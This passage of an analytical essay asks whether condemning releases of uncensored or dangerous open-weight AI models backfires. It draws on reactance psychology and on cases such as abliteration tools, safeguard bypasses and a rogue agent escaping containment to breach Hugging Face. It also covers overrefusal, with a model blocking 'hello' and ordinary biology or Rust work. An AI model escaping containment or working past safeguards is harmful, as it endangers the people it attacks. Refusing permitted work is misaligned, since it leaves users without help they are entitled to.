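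Most of the other bystanders did not punish xAI. On 6 January, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies left them up. On 12 January, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. Another developer could reasonably have concluded that a company with a very rich owner and friends in government has little to fear from condemnation. A small start-up might have concluded otherwise, but nobody has measured what either of them learned.

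The regulators also had the advantage that the image model was closed, so X could change it overnight.

### An invented example with a hundred developers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between restraint and defiance. Suppose 100 developers could each release a dangerous model this year. Ninety are bystanders, each with a 2% chance of doing so, and ten are committed defiers, each with a 10% chance. Condemnation lowers each bystander's chance from 2% to 1% and raises each defier's chance from 10% to 12%.

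| | Silence | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each of 90 bystanders | 2% | 1% |
| Chance for each of 10 defiers | 10% | 12% |
| Expected releases by bystanders | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Expected releases by defiers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Expected releases in total | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Chance of at least one release | 94% | 89% |

Condemnation backfires among the defiers here, and they may celebrate it loudly. It still prevents a quarter of the expected releases because bystanders far outnumber defiers. The defiers' chance of releasing would have to rise to 19%, almost double its starting level, before condemnation stopped reducing expected releases.

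Condemnation lowers each bystander's chance of releasing a model by one percentage point and raises each defier's by two, so it reduces the expected number of releases only if bystanders outnumber defiers by more than two to one. That ratio is plausible among companies that train large models, but defiers could easily be the majority on a forum devoted to uncensored models.

### When a single copy is enough

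The last row of the table is much less encouraging. To get it, one first works out the chance that nobody releases anything, by multiplying together every developer's chance of holding back. Under silence that is 0.98 multiplied by itself 90 times, times 0.90 multiplied by itself ten times, which comes to about 6%. Under condemnation the figures are 0.99 and 0.88, and the answer is about 11%. The chance of at least one release therefore drops only from about 94% to 89%. (This assumes that the developers decide independently. If one release makes the next seem less shameful, the sums change.)

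Which row matters depends on how the harm comes about. If each dangerous model is a separate website with its own users and victims, a quarter fewer releases might mean roughly a quarter less harm, and condemnation has done something valuable. But if the first release is a set of weights that anybody can copy, everyone who wants the model can have it, so the second and third releases may add little risk. In that case, persuading 89 out of 90 bystanders to hold back achieves almost nothing if the last one goes ahead.

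Restraint can still give defenders more time. If the releases in the example came at a steady rate through the year, the average wait for the first would be a little over four months under silence and about five and a half under condemnation. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. By the same reasoning, Z.ai's two weeks helped, though probably not very much.

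Restraint also matters more when few people are able to make the release. If the example had only nine bystanders and one defier, with the same percentages, condemnation would reduce the chance of at least one release from 25% to about 20%. The most capable open-weight models are closer to this smaller case, because few companies can train them. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GLM-5.3 in general ability. But in August 2026 it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. While Z.ai held back, people could not download an equivalent from Kimi's maker. Abliteration is closer to the opposite extreme, since thousands of hobbyists can do it.

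Even for weights, the claim that "a single copy is enough" can be an exaggeration. Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence of safety, because attackers seldom announce which tools they used. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it falls well short of showing that the model can carry out an attack on demand.

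GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed, so many people depend on others to compress or host it. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the original and 74,544 of compressed versions from one outside group, Unsloth. People who compress or host models often have companies, customers and reputations to protect, so critics who condemn a model soon after its release might still persuade some of them not to work on it.

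## The case made by uncensored-model developers: usefulness and principle, not rebellion

Both cases above assume that the people condemned care what admirers on a forum or investors think of them. Some makers of uncensored models say they publish them because refusals obstruct lawful work, or because nobody else should decide what a program on their own computer will answer. If those are their real reasons, condemnation gives them no new motive to publish a model and little motive to stop.

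### Hartford's four reasons

Eric Hartford set out an early version of this case in 2023, after people asked how he had made uncensored versions of several open-weight models. At the time, developers often trained small models on answers collected from ChatGPT, so the models picked up ChatGPT's refusals as well. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, accepted that refusals were a good thing in a public chatbot and that OpenAI's were mostly sensible. But he wanted people to be able to choose something else, and he gave four reasons:

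1. Values differ. He thought ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and progressive politics, and that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserved a model of their own.
2. Refusals block lawful uses. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, some adults want erotic role-play, and a person can wonder how bombs work without meaning to build one.
3. People own their computers. A toaster or a car does what its owner wants, and he expected the same of a model.
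4. Anyone who wants to give a model a different set of values has to start from one that doesn't already have OpenAI's.

The argument from ownership is persuasive about what someone runs at home, but it is weaker as a defence of publishing, because a release norm concerns what a person gives to strangers. Hartford answered that users are responsible for what they do with a model, just as they are with a knife. A critic could reply that someone who gives knives to everybody who asks has some responsibility too, and calling that person or the developer reckless doesn't settle the disagreement.

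The argument from differing values is also incomplete. Removing a model's refusals does not give it Christian or Muslim values, so someone still has to add them. One reader commented on the post to ask how Hartford could pick out "biased" answers to remove without relying on his own bias.

Uncensored models also do much more than a novelist needs. Bahrad Sokhansanj tested 20 of them for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. They complied with more than 75% of requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, up from almost none before they were modified.

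### From personal freedom to power

By 2026 the argument was more about power. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of a popular abliteration tool, complained to NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and said he did not want to work in the "stifling intellectual climate" this creates. He also warned that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

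He has a point about who gets access to which models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Weidmann's remedy would give unrestricted models to people nobody has vetted. He accepts that criminals will use them, and thinks this is true of any tool. NPR reported that a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls.

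Security specialists make a narrower argument. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they may gain more than attackers from wide access to capable models. He also wants American companies to release more open-weight models. But he concedes that removing an open model's safety training can make it more useful to attackers than a closed model. The closed models he favours would also come with monitoring and abuse detection, which a downloaded model lacks. His argument therefore supports giving defenders capable models more than it supports releasing uncensored ones.

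### The break-in at Hugging Face

Probably the best evidence that refusals obstruct legitimate work comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Staff wanted to use AI to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyze the incident log with leading commercial models through the providers' APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the log, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

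The agent ran on OpenAI technology and had escaped containment, as Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported the following week. Supporters of open models could hardly have asked for a better story. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented it as a reversal of the tale in which closed models protect everyone from open ones. As Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported, the Trump administration's former AI czar, David Sacks, cited it as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". (His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restricting them before.)

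The company was more modest in its own post, and added that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It is an even weaker argument for uncensored models, because Hugging Face's staff got round the problem by running Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 themselves, without removing its refusals first.

The commercial providers also had a reason to be cautious. The same Reuters story, as published by teiss, reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into helping by posing as defenders. A safeguard based only on the text of a request can't easily distinguish attackers from defenders. Providers could instead check who is asking. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack.

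### Claude Fable 5 and the word "hello"

The complaints about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, concern more ordinary work. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from the next day, describes a user whose session triggered the safeguards when they had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help with a security architect's résumé. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 also refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test.

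Anthropic did not deny any of this. It wrote that it had set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It had also left a much wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, and had blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

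In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise filter that was still meant to catch dangerous biology requests. In the company's own tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, which suggests that most of those it had handed over before were harmless. Professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for work such as virology or drug development.

The US government restricted Fable 5 in June after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In July it-daily's *False Positives* reported that programmers were running into blocks when their files contained words such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust. Pressure on a company over jailbreaks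 can therefore lead to more refusals, and so to more of the frustration that makers of uncensored models appeal to, even if nobody admires the jailbreakers.

But frustrated biologists probably didn't download uncensored models by the thousands. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, the system normally passed it to another Anthropic model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, so the user could still get an answer. The most common size among the models Sokhansanj catalogued was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a home computer but far smaller than the leading open-weight models. Opus 4.8 would probably have helped a biologist more than a model of that size. For fiction or role-play, a small uncensored model may well be good enough.

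### Limits that users could not see

Some people were angrier about secrecy than about refusals. Anthropic had disclosed, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's.

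Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limits visible. In the explanation Willison (2026) quotes, it said it had hidden the safeguard to ship quickly, since visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". In experiments by Hahl and colleagues, a candidate who openly broke the rules seemed more authentic only to people with a grievance against those in charge. Anthropic had just given some people a new grievance of this kind. If they later see the company condemn an open-weight release, they may sympathise more readily with its developer, so a complaint that began as purely practical could still help the condemnation backfire.

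### What the counts include

If makers of uncensored models mostly want useful tools, their output should depend on what they have to work with more than on who has denounced them. The obvious place to look is the number of models they publish, but published totals vary. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reached a higher figure than either Sokhansanj or NPR, largely because all three counted different things:

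| Source | Total on Hugging Face | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | Over 6,000 in May 2026, about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models only |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 in September 2025 | Repositories labelled with words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, inferred from their training data and the models they came from |

Sokhansanj's total includes role-play models whose makers may not have been trying to remove refusals in general. It also includes many repackaged copies. More than half of the repositories hold files in a format designed for home computers, and a single account, apparently run by one person converting models in bulk, hosts 1,593 of them.

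Lin and colleagues also counted models that were never trained to refuse. Companies usually train a base model first and teach it to refuse later, and some also publish the base model. One base model, from the French company Mistral, had over 19 million downloads, more than any other model in the study.

NPR's figures cover only one family of methods, so part of the tenfold rise may come from people who switched from older methods to abliteration. The figures are still the only ones in the table that compare two dates.

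The repositories Sokhansanj counted made up less than 0.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, and their 43 million recorded downloads were only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular unmodified model. Commercial hosts seem to avoid uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The hosts may be protecting their reputations, as defenders of condemnation would expect, or their customers may not be asking for these models.

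### New base models, easier tools or defiance

Uploads of uncensored models seem to follow the supply of good models to modify. Sokhansanj noticed that uploads jumped after major open-weight releases, including Llama 2 and Mistral's first model in 2023. Growth appeared to slow in 2025, when fewer notable models came out.

Makers also changed which models they worked on. The share of uncensored repositories based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, as Qwen models became more popular around the world. The share based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, perhaps because Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. This is roughly what one would expect of people who want a capable model that is easy to adapt, whereas people who mainly wanted to defy Microsoft might have kept working on Phi.

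The timing of one episode is also evidence against defiance as the main cause. NPR reported that Weidmann's tool had been gaining popularity since February 2026, about two months before members of Congress watched the demonstration that alarmed Andy Ogles. His "black market" remark may have brought the tool more attention, but it cannot have started its rise in popularity.

However, Sokhansanj did not compare the upload dates with the dates of any condemnations. A prominent open-weight release also tends to attract criticism, so a jump in uploads after a release may also be a jump after a condemnation. A better test would take models of similar quality released at about the same time, some condemned by officials or companies and some not, and count the uncensored versions of each. Hugging Face records when people create repositories, so this test is possible.

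Totals would still be weak evidence of individual motives. Thousands of people could be responding to easier tools while the few makers who account for most downloads are responding to insults.

### Curiosity, applause and money

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models about why they do it. Many did it out of curiosity or for fun. Most meant no harm, and some worried about the harm that others might do. The researchers also found that community mattered a great deal. People shared their successes and built on one another's attempts, so someone who started out of curiosity could easily carry on partly for the praise.

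The interviews took place when ChatGPT was new, before most of the condemnation at issue here. They also covered people who attack models through prompts, who may differ from people who publish altered weights. Anyone with criminal aims would have had good reason to turn down an interview.

Hartford's post suggests more than one motive. His list of what uncensored models are for runs from science and freedom to "sexy stories and the lulz", internet slang for laughs, often at someone else's expense. He also told readers who opposed such models altogether that they weren't very interesting people and were probably on the wrong blog. Becker's dance musicians talked about squares in much the same way. One commenter accused Hartford of presenting a wish for erotic role-play as a fight for justice. Even if that were true, it would mean that he wanted a useful product and was shy about the use,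 not that he wanted to be admired for defiance.

Some people are in it for the money. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. The people who made the underlying models may see little of this, since at least a quarter of those models were being used in breach of their licences. (Hartford's blog profile asks for donations.)

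The stated reasons may still be sincere, since a person can believe that adults should control their own software and also enjoy being talked about. Whether condemnation backfires depends on which motive determines the person's next decision. Someone who publishes for applause might lose interest if nobody objected, while someone who wants help with a novel will probably carry on whether or not anyone in Congress disapproves.

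Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. He is therefore responding to pressure, but more to the prospect of exclusion than to disgrace. His response would make later releases harder to stop, whether or not it raises his standing.

Sincere belief can also make people more defiant. Sherman's first condition for defiance is that the person punished sees the punishment as unfair. A developer who thinks he is offering a lawful tool is more likely to see condemnation as unfair than one who knows he is showing off.

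AI companies can address the practical complaints by refusing fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did with biology in August. They can do less for people who, like Hartford, object to any refusal from a program on their own computer.

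## Does forbidding something make people want it more?

Hartford's statement that his computer should do what he wants is close to the starting point of reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). Brehm thought that when people believe they are free to do something and then feel somebody threatening that freedom, they want to get it back. They may want the forbidden thing more than if nobody had objected.

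Condemnation could therefore increase demand for uncensored models, and perhaps supply, even if nobody admired the people who make them. Psychologists have looked for this kind of effect for sixty years, often by studying students who read health advice.

### Brehm's theory, step by step

People have a freedom, in Brehm's sense, if they know they could do something and feel capable of doing it. Losing access to open weights can therefore cause resentment in a hobbyist who has downloaded a dozen models, but not in someone who has never heard of open weights.

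The next element is a threat to that freedom. Anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise counts, including an attempt at persuasion. Brehm distinguished threats from elimination, which stops people from exercising the freedom altogether. A speech in Congress against abliterated models is a threat. If Hugging Face deleted every copy it hosts, that would be closer to elimination.

A threat to a person's freedom produces reactance, an unpleasant state that pushes the person to restore that freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) also lists indirect ways: watching others do it, insulting whoever made the threat, denying that there is any danger, or doing something similar instead. A programmer who resents an official's denunciation of an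 uncensored model might download the model, or might just call the official a censor.

The effect on onlookers matters most for the standing of the person condemned. Someone who would never publish a model may regain a little of their own sense of freedom by cheering for a person who does. That would give admirers a motive to cheer even if they belonged to no subculture. Cheering might also take the place of action, because people who have vented feel less need to do anything else.

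*Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), reviews what makes reactance stronger. More severe threats to freedom provoke more of it, and so do messages that are obviously trying to persuade. People who feel safe and certain react more than people who feel unsure. Brehm also expected more reactance when nothing else would meet the same need, but few researchers have tested this. People can feel reactance on somebody else's behalf, although their bodies respond more slowly than when they are the target.

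Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, describe a later version of the theory in which reactance also depends on the chance of getting the freedom back, and is weakest when that is either very easy or impossible. This could explain why people react more strongly just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. If so, condemning a model that is already on thousands of computers might provoke little reactance, since the freedom to run it is hardly in danger, while a bill to ban such models might provoke a lot. Weidmann was preparing for takedowns that had not yet happened, which fits the pattern, but prudence would explain it equally well.

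Psychologists are less sure what repeated threats do. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral", in which a first threat makes people angry and quicker to notice the next one. They also describe a "reactance decoy" effect, in which people vent at the first message and have less resistance left for the second. If a chatbot has just refused a user's request, a company's statement against uncensored models might therefore irritate that user either more or less than it otherwise would.

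### Measuring anger and hostile thoughts

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, and for years researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. If people did the opposite of what a message advised, researchers could attribute this to reactance when the message might simply have been bad.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen reported two experiments, on flossing and student drinking, that compared four ways of describing reactance. According to Reynolds-Tylus, participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message had made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also wrote down their thoughts, and assistants counted those that were hostile to the message. Describing reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts fitted the data best. Stephen Rains (2013) later pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and found the same.

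Writing down thoughts and coding them is slow, so many researchers now use ready-made statements. The questionnaire in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, included "This message makes me feel irritated" and "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable".

It also had separate statements about threats to freedom, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". Researchers need these because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar. Similarly, a developer who responds furiously to Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 may be angry because they think its figures are wrong, or that Anthropic is attacking a competitor. That would be anger without reactance, and gentler wording would do little to prevent it.

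### How large the effects are

In a typical experiment, researchers write two versions of the same advice. One is full of phrases like "you must" and "it is impossible to deny", while the other uses "perhaps" and "maybe". They randomly assign people to read one version, measure their anger and hostile thoughts, and ask whether they agree with the advice or intend to follow it.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis by Li and Shi, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

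| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | .21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Forceful wording and reactance overall | .20 |
| Anger and being persuaded | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and being persuaded | −.18 |

It made no significant difference whether a message stressed the benefits of following the advice or the costs of ignoring it.

These effects are small. With a correlation of .20 and equal groups, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect of wording on persuasion through anger should be even smaller, roughly −.05 (.21 × −.23). This estimate is crude because wording can also affect persuasion in other ways. The −.23 correlation may also be too strong, since people who already disagree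 with advice are likely to find it annoying.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The findings mostly agreed with the theory, but results varied widely between studies, partly with participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and weaker persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and possibly stronger among men. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a critic can't count on preventing reactance just by removing some of those features from a denunciation.

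A more basic problem is that these researchers mostly compared forceful advice with gentle advice. Showing that a forceful message backfires requires comparing it with no message, because it could persuade fewer people than a gentle one and still persuade more than silence would. Critics can therefore learn something from the meta-analyses about how to condemn a release, but very little about whether to condemn it at all.

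### Wanting something and doing it

People can be angry at a message, or want what it forbids, without acting on those feelings. Mann and Ward (2001), in *Forbidden Fruit*, compared people who had to avoid a food with people who chose to avoid it. Both groups thought about the food more, but only those who had to avoid it wanted it more, and even they did not overeat it. Similarly, someone may become curious about a condemned model but never download it.

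People sometimes do more of what they are told not to do. Bensley and Wu (1991) found that college students drank more after reading a domineering message against alcohol than after reading a mild one. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a 1989 study by Engs and Hanson, who found more drinking among under-age college students after the United States raised the drinking age to 21.

A ban can reduce a behaviour overall even if it backfires in one group. Wagenaar and Toomey (2002) reviewed four decades of research on the drinking age and concluded that, on balance, higher drinking ages went with less drinking and fewer traffic crashes. The law seems to have reduced drinking overall, even if some students drank out of defiance. However, laws do more than express disapproval. A bar can lose its licence for serving teenagers, a penalty that can't be applied to someone who posts models under a pseudonym.

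### Warning labels and forbidden fruit

In *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, Wren summarises three experiments that Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996. They tested whether warnings about violence put people off a television film (tainted fruit) or attract them to it (forbidden fruit). Warnings made violent films more attractive, especially when they came from the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on health. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting instructions were particularly interested in the films with warnings.

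In the third experiment, Bushman and Stack compared a label that said only that a film contained some violence with one that added "viewer discretion is advised". The second label made people more interested in the film than the first did. By analogy, reporting that a model helps with cyberattacks should provoke less reactance than adding that nobody should download it.

In a later review of such studies, Bushman and Cantor (2003) found an average effect of .25 among males and almost none (.003) among females. If most makers and users of uncensored models are men, as seems likely, the average for both sexes would understate the effect on them.

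However, the early experiments may have exaggerated the attraction. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) point out that Bushman and Stack gave their college students only a paragraph about each invented film, then printed the warning in capitals between asterisks. Real packaging has pictures, a plot summary and a small symbol in the corner.

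Gosselt and colleagues therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but little-known films and games, and varied the age ratings and warning symbols at random. The pupils rated the products' attractiveness out of 10. Products they were too young for scored 6.01, those they were old enough for scored 6.02, and those without an age rating scored 6.00. Warnings about violence, sex and bad language did not raise the scores either. Covers with warnings scored 5.94 and those without scored 6.08, and among pupils aged 9 to 11 the warnings made the products significantly less attractive. The researchers also found no forbidden-fruit effect among the 270 pupils who were both more rebellious and keener on thrills than average.

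Someone browsing Hugging Face is in a similar position to these pupils. They can see how big a model is, which model it came from and how many people have downloaded it, so they might hardly notice a short warning on the page. A denunciation that makes the news is more like the capitals and asterisks.

Warnings can also attract people by telling them what is inside. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, call this the "promising fruit" effect. They had 41 people choose repeatedly between pairs of game covers. Labels attracted participants aged 12 to 17 but made no difference to adults, who were free to buy any of the games. This supports the forbidden-fruit explanation. But a label warning of violence attracted the minors about as much as an 18+ label, even though it set no age limit. With only 20 minors, the result is at most suggestive.

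A warning about an AI model may do more damage by informing people than by forbidding them, since a criminal can learn from it which model to download even if he feels no urge to rebel.

### What happened to banned books

There are many stories of censors making a book famous. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a note from 1877, reports that an English book had sold 500 copies before an attempt to suppress it and about 125,000 since. The book was probably *Fruits of Philosophy*, a pamphlet on birth control that Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh had republished to provoke a prosecution. But people rarely write about suppressed books that stayed obscure, so we need a study that includes those to tell whether suppression usually increases sales.

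*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. The study used records of library loans in 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing unusually many books, many of them about race, gender or sexuality. It compared loans of 468 banned books before and after the first ban with loans, over the same months, of 349 other books that had been about as popular.

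| Books | Change in loans relative to comparison books |
|---|---|
| The 25 most frequently banned | +12% |
| The same 25, in states with no bans | +11% |
| Of the 25, those by lesser-known authors | about +25% |
| Of the 25, those by better-known authors | no clear change |
| The other banned books | no clear change |

So the average book on the list gained almost nothing from a ban. Most of the 468 appeared only in mass bans of eight or more titles, where attention was split among the books. The 25 exceptions received more news coverage and tweets, and among them the gains went to the books most visible on Twitter.

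This looks more like an effect of publicity than of defiance. Readers in states without bans had lost no freedom, though some may have felt reactance on behalf of people elsewhere. If readers mainly wanted to defy the censors, famous authors should have benefited too. Readers could learn from a ban that a little-known book existed, but they would already have known about a famous one.

Loans of other books by the banned authors didn't rise either. People seem to have wanted the forbidden book without becoming followers of its author. This is some evidence that condemning people doesn't raise their standing, though borrowing is a rough measure of esteem.

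Ananthakrishnan and colleagues chose the 25 books by how many bans each one eventually attracted, and a book that was becoming popular anyway might have attracted more bans. But loans of the banned and comparison books had followed similar paths before the first ban. The researchers also had no figures for individual libraries, so they couldn't tell whether fewer people read the books in the places that removed them. Because the bans were local, the study doesn't show what a national ban would do.

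With these reservations, the results suggest that a politician who attacks uncensored models in general will not lead many people to any one of them. Naming an obscure model is riskier, while naming one that everybody in the field already uses probably makes little difference. Politicians may not care much whether they draw attention to a model, because the attack may help them raise money. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that Republican candidates mentioned book bans more often in fundraising emails as the bans spread, and that in conservative states this seemed to go with more donations.

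### Choosing words that leave a choice

Crano and colleagues (2017) showed adolescents anti-drug advertisements that used either controlling language, which tells people what they must do, or language that leaves the decision to them. One controlling message was "Only complete idiots would do drugs", while one of the others began "It's your health". The adolescents reported lower intentions to use cannabis after the advertisements that left the decision to them. The controlling message is also insulting, so stigma may explain the result as much as any threat to freedom does.

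Some researchers have tried reminding people, within a persuasive message, that the choice is theirs. According to Reynolds-Tylus, this reminder made a message about exercise seem less threatening in one study. In another, on recycling, it helped only when the rest of the message was forceful. In a third, on radio advertisements for organ donation, it didn't help, possibly because it was too short, at under ten words.

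Advice that offers several ways to comply has worked better so far than advice that offers one. Shen (2015) found that students felt less threatened by advice to wear sunscreen or protective clothing than by advice that mentioned only sunscreen. A critic of an AI release could similarly suggest that the developer publish its test results, invite outside testers, or give the model to a small group first.

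Stories can help because they don't seem to be trying to persuade anyone. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) had students watch either a television drama or a factual programme about teenage pregnancy. Those who watched the drama felt less that it was meant to persuade them, and students who felt this less also felt less reactance. Students with lower reactance tended to have stronger intentions to practise safer sex, even two weeks later. An account of one person who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud might persuade a model's maker more than a statement about responsibility would.

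All this is easier to apply to advice than to condemnation. A doctor can tell a patient that the decision is theirs, but a critic who calls a release reckless and adds that the developer was free to make it partly withdraws the criticism. Reynolds-Tylus notes a related difficulty in health campaigns, where explicit messages provoke more reactance but are also easier to understand. A founder wondering what investors will tolerate learns more from a blunt condemnation than from a tactful one, even if the bluntness makes its target angrier.

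### Turning rebellion towards the norm

Some campaigners have tried to use reactance instead of avoiding it. Florida's "truth" campaign began in 1998 and soon became national. Its advertisements portrayed tobacco companies as manipulative, rather than telling teenagers to stop smoking, so that refusing a cigarette became the rebellious thing to do. In one advertisement, young people piled up body bags outside a tobacco company's offices.

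Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that the national campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002, when the rate dropped from 25.3% to 18.0%. They compared places where the advertisements appeared more and less often, since teenagers weren't randomly assigned to see them. An earlier survey by Farrelly's team (2002) found that teenagers who had seen "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign by the cigarette maker Philip Morris, were more open to smoking than those who hadn't.

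Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa (2019) tested a similar idea in a randomised experiment with 362 pupils aged about 13 and 14 at a Texas school. Some had ordinary lessons about healthy eating. Others read an exposé of how food companies make junk food hard to resist and market it to children and the poor, then wrote graffiti-style corrections on food advertisements. Over the next three months, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the school cafeteria than boys who had the ordinary lessons. Girls also came to view the advertisements less favourably, but the exposé did not improve what they bought any more than the ordinary lessons did.

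Both projects relied on a story about a powerful company that was profiting from the audience and had something to hide. The missing safety report gave critics of xAI material for such a story. With uncensored models the roles are reversed, because Weidmann already tells a "truth"-style story about the leading AI companies. If one of them condemned his tool, it would be in the tobacco company's position in that story.

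Critics might do better to choose a target that hobbyists also dislike, such as a business that breaches the licences of other people's uncensored models by charging for access to them. The makers of those models might welcome the criticism, but it wouldn't stop them from publishing more models.

### What users make of a refusal

A chatbot's refusal resembles a small prohibition. It blocks one way of getting an answer, but the user can often get around it by rewording the request or switching to another model. Two groups have measured how people feel about such refusals.

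Joel Wester and colleagues (2024), in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, showed participants several styles of chatbot refusal. People found brief refusals with no explanation the most frustrating and least useful, and generally preferred refusals that steered them towards something the chatbot could help with. This fits the finding that people resist less when they have more than one option.

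In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out the details someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People disliked refusals about equally whether their purpose was innocent or harmful.

These studies recorded opinions, and neither tracked whether people then looked for an uncensored model. An irritated user might, but might also give up or use a search engine. Users can also be irritated because they didn't get help, without feeling that their freedom was threatened. A partial answer gives them both more help and more freedom, so their reactions to it can't show which explanation is right.

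### Why committed developers may react differently

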